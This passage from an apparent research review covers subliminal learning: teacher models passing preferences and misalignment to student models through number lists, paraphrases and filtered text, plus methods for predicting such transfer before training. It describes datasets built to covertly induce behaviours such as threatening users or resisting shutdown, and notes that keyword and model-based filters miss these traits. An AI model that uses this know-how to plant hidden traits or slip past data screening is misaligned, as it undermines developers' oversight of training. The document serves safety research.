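The student starts as a copy of the aligned model, so it learns only where the misaligned teacher's predictions differ from that model's. Halfway through a line of algebra, both models might give the next symbol a probability of 97%, and the student learns nothing from it. After "If the chest pain comes back, you should", the aligned model might give "call" a probability of 60% and the teacher 15%, so training there shifts the student strongly toward the teacher. A page of algebra could contain very few tokens where the predictions differ this much.

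The evidence somewhat favours this explanation. In the domain-task grid, changing the subject made little difference to how far misalignment spread, so a difference in subject alone is unlikely to account for a drop of 30 or 40 points. But the task also differs between the two sets of prompts, and the grid can't rule out that this has an effect.

Number lists complicate the idea of "room" for misbehaviour, because they pass on misalignment even though a request for ten more numbers seems to leave no room for a harmful answer. The teacher can still choose freely among hundreds of numbers, and a trait can affect that choice. Transfer probably depends on how much the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's across the text, whether or not the differences mean anything to a reader. Askin and colleagues don't report that difference for their two sets of prompts.

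The general prompts could provide a more direct test, because each is already rated for how much room it leaves for harm. Training one student model on the 80 prompts rated low and another on the 80 rated high would vary the room for harm while keeping the mix of tasks the same. A second test could use mathematics prompts that leave more room for harm, such as pupils asking whether to cheat in an exam or give up the subject. If misalignment then transferred as strongly as it did with the general prompts, the mathematical subject matter could not have been what limited transfer with the original problems.

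## How far subliminal learning depends on the training setup

Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which the topic of the training data does not predict what transfers. But most of the evidence in open models comes from one kind of experiment, which uses LoRA to train a copy of the teacher on about 10,000 number lists. If the effect occurs only under those conditions, a developer who trains differently could largely ignore it.

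### The case that LoRA causes it

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and also with full fine-tuning. The rank is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix. All students were trained on 10,000 number lists at the same learning rate. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite animal.

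| Teacher's favourite | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

Each preference that transferred rose and then fell as the rank increased, and the rank at which it peaked depended on the animal. The preference for dolphins never transferred. Full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, had no effect. The original experiments on open models used only rank 8, which helps explain why transfer appeared for so few animals.

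Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. But when they steered a teacher directly, fully fine-tuned students sometimes learned the steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently than LoRA students. So they suspect that full fine-tuning makes the effect too small to notice.

LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because the digit classifiers learn subliminally without it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company knows whether the strong results in GPT-4.1 involved LoRA.

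### Learning rate and unique data

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) point to a reply by Lawrence Feng, who reran the number-list experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in July 2026. At the learning rate Nief and colleagues had used, Feng got the same rise and fall. Feng then chose the best learning rate for each rank, discarding any model that had stopped writing coherent stories.

LoRA adds a matrix $BA$ to the model's weights. This matrix is a sum of $r$ pieces, where $r$ is the rank and each piece is a column of $B$ multiplied by a row of $A$. Nief and colleagues add the pieces without scaling them down at higher ranks, so at the same learning rate, one training step moves the weights much further at rank 256 than at rank 2. A learning rate that suits the middle ranks is therefore too low for the lowest ones.

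With a tuned learning rate, models trained with low-rank LoRA acquired the preference from 10,000 lists. Models trained with rank 256 or full fine-tuning did not, at any learning rate Feng tried. With 250,000 lists, however, the preference transferred at every rank from 2 to 256, and full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results as the number of lists grew towards a million.

The lists also have to differ from one another. Training a student on 10,000 lists forty times had less effect than training one on 25,800 lists twice, although the first student saw nearly eight times as many examples. A lack of variety may have affected Blank and colleagues' result, since the generator for their released data restarted from the same random seed for every request. By Feng's measure, the first number in each reply was about as varied as a choice among 100 equally likely numbers, compared with nearly 800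 in fresh data.

Some apparent failures of subliminal learning may also be due to how it was measured. In one full fine-tuning run on 500,000 lists, the student almost never named a cat for the first thousand steps, then seemed to change abruptly. Its probability of saying "cat" had been rising smoothly all along, but the sampling method discards unlikely words, which hid the early increase. Researchers who only counted sampled answers could have stopped too early and found no transfer.

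### Why so much data is necessary

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem. The student has to recover the teacher's vector from a finite sample of numbers that the vector has only slightly affected. An error that is very small in the first gradient can then dominate what the student finally learns.

A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the data have sensitivity $\lambda_k$ to the teacher's vector along direction $k$, so that a large $\lambda_k$ means a small shift in that direction visibly changes the numbers. If the vector's entry is $\Delta_k$, the first gradient is about $\lambda_k \Delta_k$, with a random error of about $\sqrt{\lambda_k/n}$ after $n$ examples. Training to the end amounts to dividing by $\lambda_k$, which gives

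$$\Delta_k \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\lambda_k}}.$$

Suppose two directions have sensitivities of 100 and 0.01, and the teacher's entry is 1 in both. With 100 examples, the gradient is $100 \pm 1$ in the first direction and $0.01 \pm 0.01$ in the second, so the overall gradient is accurate to about 1%. But the student's entries end up as $1 \pm 0.01$ and $1 \pm 1$. If the trait depends on the second direction, the student has learned almost nothing about it. With 10,000 examples, the second entry becomes $1 \pm 0.1$. Repeating the same 100 examples wouldn't help, because the error would be the same each time.

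*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* supports the account. It uses a technique called Fisher whitening to correct a single training step for these unequal sensitivities, which substantially improves the direction the student learns. In the example, an uncorrected step would move the student 10,000 times as far in the first direction as in the second.

Feng leaves open why students trained at low rank need less data. The account might also explain this, because a small add-on has fewer directions in which to fit noise. If this conjecture is right, any other way of restricting the student should also reduce the data it needs.

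### Where the results really conflict

Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer under full fine-tuning with only 10,000 lists. They replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector trained to make the model produce a chosen phrase. They tested nine animals and eight longer statements in four models, with four random seeds each. An ordinary prompted teacher had a meaningful effect only in Qwen2.5-7B, but the steered teacher affected all four models. The longer statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", became more probable in the students but remained unlikely answers.

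The sceptics' measurements are mostly consistent with the replies. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists from a prompted teacher produces no visible effect, but changing the teacher or adding enough lists can produce one. These results contradict the conclusion that full fine-tuning prevents subliminal learning.

Two disagreements are harder to attribute to differences in settings. The first is whether a prompted teacher's trait transfers under plain gradient descent. The second is whether traits transfer in Llama-3.1-8B. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer for cats, eagles or wolves, while Blank and colleagues found that some traits transferred. Their add-ons did differ in strength, since Blank and colleagues' main setup multiplies $BA$ by 4 and Nief and colleagues' multiplies it by 1. Running both setups on the same Llama data would show whether this difference in strength is enough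 to explain the different results.

The effect of rank reverses for preference data chosen by logit-linear selection. Feng trained a small OLMo model on the selected pairs, and its tendency to mention owls in stories and everyday answers increased with rank. The pattern didn't hold when Feng asked the model directly for its favourite animal. The training method, DPO, probably doesn't explain the reversal by itself. DPO on pairs of number lists behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning, with little transfer from 26,000 pairs and transfer at every rank from 250,000. The selected pairs are ordinary language, and their signal may be spread across more directions than a low-rank add-on can hold. Whatever the cause, developers can't rely on a higher rank, or full fine-tuning, as a general protection.

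### The system prompt can switch the trait off

Nief and colleagues' findings about context may matter more in practice than those about rank. They trained their cat students with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A rank-8 student named cats in 39.0% of answers under that prompt, 2.6% under an empty system prompt, and 1.0% under one identifying it as ChatGPT. Students trained under other prompts named cats about as often in the latter two conditions, so the preference had essentially disappeared.

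To find where the preference was stored, they switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen", and very little remained when it was active everywhere except that word. When the system prompt was empty during training, the effect depended instead on the fixed tokens that mark the turns of a chat. In both cases, the tokens that mattered were in the student's input during both training and testing.

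Changing the prompt used during training can greatly increase or decrease subliminal learning. Rank-8 students of wolf-loving teachers named wolves 20.8% of the time when the prompt in both training and testing named Qwen, and 97.9% of the time when it named ChatGPT. For cats, the same change reduced the rate from 39.0% to 0.6%. These effects could not be predicted from the animal or from the numbers the students were trained on.

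A developer who removes the system prompt for a safety test could therefore miss a trait that users will see. These experiments tested simple preferences in students trained with LoRA, and the misalignment that students acquire from number lists may depend less on the prompt. Testing a misaligned student under several system prompts would show whether it does.

### What the teacher and student have to share

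In the original experiments, number lists passed traits only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the digit classifier, the student needs to share only the starting weights of the teacher's output layers. Its hidden layers were given new random weights, and it still learned to recognise digits from noise if it had enough meaningless outputs to match. The student could also have one layer more or fewer than the teacher, or be a different kind of network.

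The reason is fairly simple. Let $z$ be the 256 numbers in a network's last hidden layer. A matrix $A$ turns them into the meaningless outputs and a matrix $C$ into the digit scores. If $A$ has at least 256 independent rows, a student that matches the teacher's outputs satisfies

$$A z_{\text{student}} = A z_{\text{teacher}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_{\text{student}} = z_{\text{teacher}},$$

and the shared $C$ then gives both networks the same digit scores. The hidden weights that produced $z$ don't appear in the argument. With a different $A$, the student would match the outputs by learning a scrambled $z$, which $C$ couldn't read.

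The student's match with the teacher also has to carry over from noise images to digits. Very wide students mostly failed because they fitted the particular noise images too closely. In the standard setup, one meaningless output was enough for about 83% accuracy if the student saw enough noise images. With only 1,000 images per epoch, accuracy levelled off near 29% no matter how many outputs Brockers and colleagues added. As with number lists, a lack of varied data limits what the student can learn.

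In earlier experiments, digit students that started from entirely different random weights did no better than chance, presumably because their output layers differed too. So the result narrows the requirement that teacher and student share a starting model. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because they use one output layer for both numbers and animal names, and models that share that layer normally share everything else.

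Long and Paulo (2026) provide more direct evidence from language models in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They changed a model's favourite animal by training it on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher, and excluding certain numbers from the training objective. The numbers that worked best varied from model to model, even when the models differed only in their random seed or the order of their pretraining data. Those models had learned from the same human text, so what they had read about animals can't explain why the numbers differed.

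All these models were trained on modern text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 1930. The early experiments measure how surprising later events are to the model and test whether it can learn Python from examples, so they don't show whether it picks up traits from unrelated data.

### Ordinary text between model families

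Text with some meaning can carry a preference from one model family to another. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (November 2025), draganover, Bhongade and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B give very short answers to everyday requests while expressing a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that referred to the subject, first with keyword filters and then with a language model that had been told what to look for. Students from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, trained on the remaining answers, all began to name the subject as a favourite. The Qwen and OLMo students seemed about as susceptible as the Gemma students. Students trained on answers given without the expressed love didn't change.

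These answers carry more meaning than number lists. One pro-British answer compares winter to a tweed cloak, and a pro-Catholic answer compares homework to a crown of thorns. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* therefore acknowledges that the transfer isn't strictly subliminal.

To test how much a language model could detect, a reader of the post gave Claude Opus 4.5 an explanation of the experiment and 1,000 examples from each dataset, with the most obvious ones removed. Claude identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and failed on Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had asked Claude a vaguer question, whether the data might be poisoned and how, and it got one of three datasets right. By contrast, language models have not reliably found the trait in number lists.

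The researchers and their critics disagree about whether this is the same phenomenon. The researchers argue that in both cases many small effects on the model add up, and the only difference is that ordinary text shifts different models in the same direction. The critics prefer to call it subtle generalisation, because tweed really is associated with Britain and any model can learn that, whereas a link between a number and owls may exist only inside one model. Both descriptions of the mechanism could be right, but the critics' distinction is more useful for screening data.

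Filtering with a language model made the transfer less precise. Catholic data then tended to produce a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. Students of the pro-Stalin teacher often preferred Lenin, and those of the pro-British teacher sometimes preferred Ireland. The reported rates don't count these near misses, so they understate how far the students changed. The near misses also suggest that faint cues about the broader topic survive the filter, although training on number lists can produce near misses too.

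Researchers could test this by having a much stronger model delete every answer it flags as hinting at the preference, then training new students on the rest. If unrelated students still acquired the preference, the signal would have to lie in associations too faint for that model to detect.

### Paraphrases

In a paraphrase, the original text fixes the meaning and the teacher chooses only the wording. Bozoukov and colleagues reported in December 2025 that misalignment can pass to a student through paraphrases. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu also report subliminal learning from faithful paraphrases. Blank and colleagues' steering-vector results also held for the kind of data Bozoukov and colleagues used.

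Trait transfer through faithful paraphrases counts strongly against screening by content, because the paraphrases have the same subject and make the same claims as the harmless originals. The signal may still depend on meaning, though. A teacher model with a preference for the sea might write that prices "ebbed" where the source says they fell, and any model could learn from that word choice. Alternatively, the signal may consist of accidental links that mainly affect models related to the teacher. Training students from several model families on the same paraphrases would help to separate the two possibilities, since meaningful word choices should affect all the students.

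### Using one model's data to train another

The risk of subliminal learning is greatest when the teacher and student come from the same starting model, for example when a company uses one fine-tuned version of its model to write training data for the next. Full fine-tuning offers little protection if there are hundreds of thousands of distinct examples. Small trial runs are also less informative with full fine-tuning, because the effect may not appear at that scale.

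Choosing a teacher from a different model family from the student should prevent most trait transfer through number lists. It protects less against transfer through ordinary prose, because models from different families share many associations. Rewriting a trusted dataset with a model can also make it unsafe, since the rewriting model becomes a teacher. A developer who knows that model's preferences should test the student for those and related preferences, using the system prompt that users will have.

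## How well transfer can be predicted before training

Developers often learn about side effects only once a model is in use. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, give the example of a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered after deployment. Activation distance can rank prompts within one fine-tuned model, and steerability helps predict which of a teacher model's known traits will transfer to a student. Neither measure helps much when developers have an unfamiliar dataset and don't already suspect a particular side effect.

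Some of the other available methods need only the data and the starting model, while others need an already fine-tuned model. Most also need the developer to name the behaviour in advance.

| Method | Needs a fine-tuned model? | Needs a named behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | no | no | a guess at the behaviour |
| Adding the data's average activations | no | yes | a predicted rate |
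| Projecting onto a trait direction | no | yes | a score for each example |
| Influence estimates | yes | yes | a score for each example |
| Recovering a hidden prompt | no | no | a written description |
| Fitting a line between two domains | yes, several | yes | a predicted rate in the second domain |

### Reading the data

The easiest way to predict transfer is to read the data and guess. To test how well this works, Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. The examples look like ordinary training data, but each dataset makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Many of the datasets came from an automated search.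 It kept candidates that looked natural and changed a small Qwen model in ways that language models failed to guess.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read samples from 64 of the datasets and, for each dataset, picked one of the eight behaviours they expected it to cause. They were right in 63% of trials, and a version of GPT-5.6 was right in 86%. Random guessing would score 50% because most datasets cause several of the behaviours, and any of them counted as correct.

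GPT-5.6's 86% score overstates how well it predicted transfer from the data. It picked the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues think this behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it used to answer with stock disclaimers. Still, GPT-5.6 picked the intended behaviour far more often than chance, which shows that a strong model can infer a good deal from the data.

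The test is harder than usual because the search favoured datasets whose effects are difficult to guess, but the list of eight options makes it easier than predicting side effects in practice. When a model had to write four guesses without a list, none matched for 19% of the whole collection.

These side effects also depend less on the particular model than those of number lists do. Ye and colleagues tried the datasets on five other Qwen and Llama models, and 72% caused their behaviour in all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect the language models had predicted and 53% for those whose effect none of them had. The predictable effects may come from associations that most models share, which would explain the difference. However, some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when the researchers fine-tuned on them again, and no method that uses only the data and the starting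 model can predict differences between two such runs.

### Adding the data's average activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, a February paper from Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, try to imitate the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. They average the starting model's activations over the training examples, as in measuring activation distance, but at every layer. Call this average $\bar{h}$. Then they ask the starting model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations $a$ as it answers:

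$$\tilde{a} = a + c\,\bar{h}.$$

The scaling factor $c$ sets the strength of the push. If 25% of the answers name pandas after the push, the predicted rate for a fine-tuned model is also 25%. In the reported timings, making this prediction took between a tenth and just over a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The method was tested on data from teacher models that strongly favoured pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City, after anything that revealed the preference had been removed. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject as its favourite.

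| Subject | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Screening the data with keywords, or with GPT-4o as a judge, scored zero on all four. This is weaker evidence against screening than it seems, because keyword filters and language models had already cleaned the data, so more of the same was unlikely to find much. GPT-4o also judged only one response at a time, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had some success with similar data when it could read many examples together.

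The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers, from a teacher with no preference, also made the model nearly stop naming New York (0.8%). The biased data therefore left the model slightly more likely to name New York than the ordinary data did, but some other effect of the training lowered the rate by much more. The method also failed to predict that effect for the ordinary data.

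The choice of scaling factor raises a more basic doubt, because Wang and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to what fine-tuning later produced, this isn't a forecast, because a developer would need to know that result to choose the factor. Their appendix describes a different rule, which takes the factor that brings out the behaviour most while the model still writes coherently. A developer could follow that rule before training, but it can never predict a fall, because a factor of zero gives the starting model back and the highest rate in the range is therefore never lower than the starting rate. That alone could account for the error on New York. They also recorded a forecast as zero if it differed from the starting rate by less than a threshold, which varied by model and task. A fair test would use some datasets to set the factor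 and the threshold, and then forecast the results for others.

The Reagan figures show another limit. At a factor of 2, the rate was between 17.6% and 21.4% whether the average came from four examples or 256. At a factor of 3, it fell because the model began to produce nonsense. Adding a vector to every layer apparently can't raise the rate to 98.4% while keeping the model coherent, as fine-tuning can. A developer could use the method to look for signs of a problem, but not to judge how serious it will be.

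The same paper also tests safety. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson showed that fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions, often lists or arithmetic problems, can weaken a model's refusals. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless instructions from that work, half on safety topics, along with secure and insecure code. They measured how often Qwen3-14B complied with 200 attack prompts. Before fine-tuning, it complied 40.75% of the time.

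| Training data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on other topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Instructions on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

All four forecasts have the right direction, although the smallest actual rise, 1.1 points, could easily be chance. The method ranked both sets of instructions as more dangerous than both sets of code, but the code was more dangerous. For the safety-topic instructions, subtracting the average raised the rate about as much as adding it did (48.00% against 47.25%), so some of the predicted danger may come from disturbing the model rather than from the data. Disturbance alone can't explain the rise, since adding random vectors lowered the rate to 35.68%.

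### Projecting examples onto a trait direction

The average activation of a dataset includes everything its examples have in common, even things the model already does. Chen, Arditi and colleagues addressed this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) by comparing each training answer with the answer the model would have written itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate their formula and test it. Let $v$ be a persona vector, that is, a steering vector for a trait such as evil. For a training prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and the model's own answer $y'$, the score is

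$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big].$$

If the training answer is at 5 along the evil direction and the model's own answer is at 1, the example scores 4, because learning it would push the model towards evil. If both answers were at 5, the score would be 0, because the training answer would be no more evil than the model's own. Most of the compute goes into generating the model's own answer, $y'$, for every prompt. The vector filter skips this step and uses only $v \cdot a(x, y)$.

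Kowal and colleagues show that this score roughly approximates an influence estimate. The approximation omits, among other things, a matrix that measures how similarly the model's activations respond to weight changes on the training prompt and on the test prompt. This matrix plays the same role as the similarity term in the argument from closeness. Without it, the score is computed as if every lesson carried over equally well to every prompt, so it is probably least accurate when the test prompts are unlike the training data.

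One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half good and half bad examples. It scored every example, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the models again. On misaligned opinions and bad medical advice, projection was better than ordinary influence functions at finding the examples that made the model evil. On school mathematics with mistakes in the solutions, projection was less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

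The vector filter was also tested on real data from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning an untuned Qwen2-7B on all of the English part raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. A developer could apply the filter before any training. However, the evil scores differ by less than two points, so it is still unclear how well the filter works when ordinary data cause a serious problem.

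### Estimating the influence of each example

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\phi(\theta)$ measure the behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$, let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights after fine-tuning. The influence of $z$ is

$$-\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*).$$

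Training on $z$ moves the weights along $-\nabla \ell$, and $\nabla\phi$ is the direction that increases the behaviour most. The estimate is large when these two directions align. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, shrinks the movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, because changes there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

$H$ is far too big to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. Even with an approximation, Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time spent on $H$. Projection took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

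Early results gave little sign that influence estimates reveal links that topic misses. Kowal and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the most influential examples often shared many words with the test input, and a 2022 study in which simple word matching traced facts to their source as well as influence methods did, or better. They attribute this to measuring influence on a single test answer. In one such answer, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions recommended a black-market weapon for revenge, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers instead measured influence on the evil direction, a method they call concept influence, they found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Concept influence was also the best of their four methods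 at finding harmful examples in all four datasets.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues dealt with the single-answer problem differently. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer by how misaligned it was compared with the others to the same question, so that features all the answers shared, such as being in English, cancelled out. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored the examples. They then removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned again from scratch, with 12 runs for each condition.

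| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that a harm classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Every example in this dataset is bad career advice, so the broad subject can't explain why some are more influential than others. In one of the most influential examples, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is told to avoid all courses and spend six months watching home-renovation shows. In one of the least influential, an experienced business analyst is told to consider a beginners' Excel class. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but Paulo and colleagues found that choosing training data by those qualities changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

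The subject of the test questions made little difference either. Scores calculated from questions about the model's worldview also predicted which examples would cause dangerous answers to questions about emergencies. Some of the effect may come from how well each example teaches the task. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the dataset gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset.

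All these scores come from a model that is already misaligned, so they explain a past training run. They would be predictive if scores from one model could guide the training of another. Paulo and colleagues tested this and found that scores from Qwen and Llama models were somewhat useful for OLMo, but generally less useful than OLMo's own. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, it was sometimes negative. Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so the disagreement between models is much larger than the noise between runs. A developer could use an old model's scores to clean data for a new one, but would probably miss some of the examples that matter most.

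### Recovering a hidden trait as a written prompt

Projection and influence estimates are useful only to someone who already suspects a particular trait. The method that Hu and colleagues published in September 2026 needs no suspect, because it searches for the system prompt that makes a dataset most predictable. Suppose a teacher with system prompt $s^*$ wrote the data, and let $L(s)$ be the starting model's average loss on them under prompt $s$. Then

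$$L(s) - L(s^*) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never negative. No prompt can predict the data better than the one that produced them, at least if there are unlimited data and nobody has filtered them.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Hu and colleagues search in two stages. First, they replace the system prompt with 128 vectors that don't have to correspond to words, and adjust them until the model predicts the data well. Then, with those vectors in place, they ask the model to repeat its system prompt. The replies are unreliable, so they build the prompt one sentence at a time. In each round, they generate 64 candidates, measure how well each predicts 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

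For number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the best recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Across four animals, the recovered prompts gave an average loss of 0.437, compared with 0.523 for an empty prompt and 0.410 for the teacher's real prompt. Almost all of the recovered prompts named the teacher's animal, but standard methods that search directly for text never produced a prompt that did. One of those methods reached a loss of 0.452 with gibberish, so a prompt can predict the data fairly well even if a reader can learn nothing from it.

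The method also worked on ordinary preference data that the researchers had selected to convey sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which another language model could usually name the trait. This almost never happened with randomly chosen preference data. The low false-alarm rate matters because most datasets a developer checks will be harmless. Some recovered prompts contain invented details, such as a warning about being judgmental about carbohydrates.

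Finding a trait this way doesn't mean that it will transfer, since the search also works on lists that leave the student unchanged. A developer could use the search to decide what to test for after training, but not to predict the result. All the main experiments also used data with a deliberately hidden trait. In a dataset that causes harm by accident, there may be no single prompt to find.

### Predicting one domain from another

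In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Carnegie Mellon University, November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues ask the narrower question of how often a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice will give unsafe advice about home repairs, given the share of medical questions it answers unsafely.

They convert each rate with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. After this conversion, the rates in the two domains lie close to a straight line:

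$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

For instance, with an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.5 and a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of repair questions. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the prediction for repair questions would be 54%.

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models from four families at learning rates from far too low to far too high. For each pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted all five models. In 14 pairs, covering unsafe advice and sycophancy, it accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2 \ge 0.9$). The wide range of learning rates makes such a high $R^2$ easier to get, because the lowest rates change nothing in either domain and higher ones change both, so almost any transfer would produce a strong upward trend.

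They also ran a stricter test, fitting the line to four models and predicting the fifth. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had an $R^2$ below zero. The lowest, −6.81, was for OLMo trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking. The error of 14 points wasn't much larger than usual, but OLMo's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, so guessing the average would have been more accurate.

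A developer can use the line only after fine-tuning a model and measuring its rate in the training domain, so the line reduces testing more than training. For some datasets, a developer could guess that rate fairly well before training, since models fine-tuned only on bad advice in a domain usually learn to give it.

The line also has to be fitted separately for each judge. On the same 547,156 answers, Mukherjee and colleagues' safety rubric marked 25.4% as unsafe, and the standard misalignment rubric marked 4.3%. The rates lay close to a line under either rubric, but a line fitted to one rubric's rates could not predict the other's.

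The usual ways of restraining fine-tuning moved models along the line without changing its slope much. In Qwen2.5-14B, different LoRA ranks and penalties on large weights changed the slope by at most 0.13. The choice of layers had a larger effect. Training only the first three layers on medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, while training only the last three gave 0.37.

A shallower slope doesn't guarantee less harm, since the intercept may differ. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of runs with nearly the same rate in the training domain. Across all these pairs, training the last layers reduced unsafe answers outside that domain by a median of only 2 percentage points. Where both models had learned the behaviour well, with rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference to the slope.

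### Whether the slopes follow topical closeness

If topical similarity determined transfer, the line for medicine and a closely related subject should be steeper, or at least higher, than the line for medicine and a distant one. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test this prediction, but several of their results are evidence against a simple version of the idea.

In OLMo, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 0.82, while the slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16. The cosine between the average embeddings of two subjects is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. Nearest-neighbour similarity can differ by direction, because each medical question might have a close match among the sports questions without the reverse being true. But the texts were the same for the other four models, whose slopes from sports to medicine were higher, between 0.39 and 0.66.

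The results for different layers are harder to reconcile with topical similarity. Training the last three layers instead of the first three lowers the slope for home repairs from 0.63 to 0.37. The training examples, test questions and starting model's activations stay the same, so every similarity measure taken before training does too. Similarity might still determine which subjects are affected most under a given training method.

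Models trained to be sycophantic about legal questions were sycophantic about as often when the subject was finance, security or sport, so the distance between subjects seems to have had little effect. In all of these domains, though, the user states a mistaken belief and the model agrees with it, so a measure of similarity between tasks would have predicted the result.

All of the unsafe domains involve giving advice, so the slopes can't show how subject compares with task or format. They could still provide a fair test of subject alone, which would involve choosing a similarity measure in advance, ranking the ten pairs of unsafe domains by it, and comparing the ranking with the rate each line predicts when half the answers in the training domain are unsafe. The ten pairs come from only two training subjects, so the test would detect a strong relationship but could easily miss a moderate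 one.

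## Whether training examples can be judged one at a time

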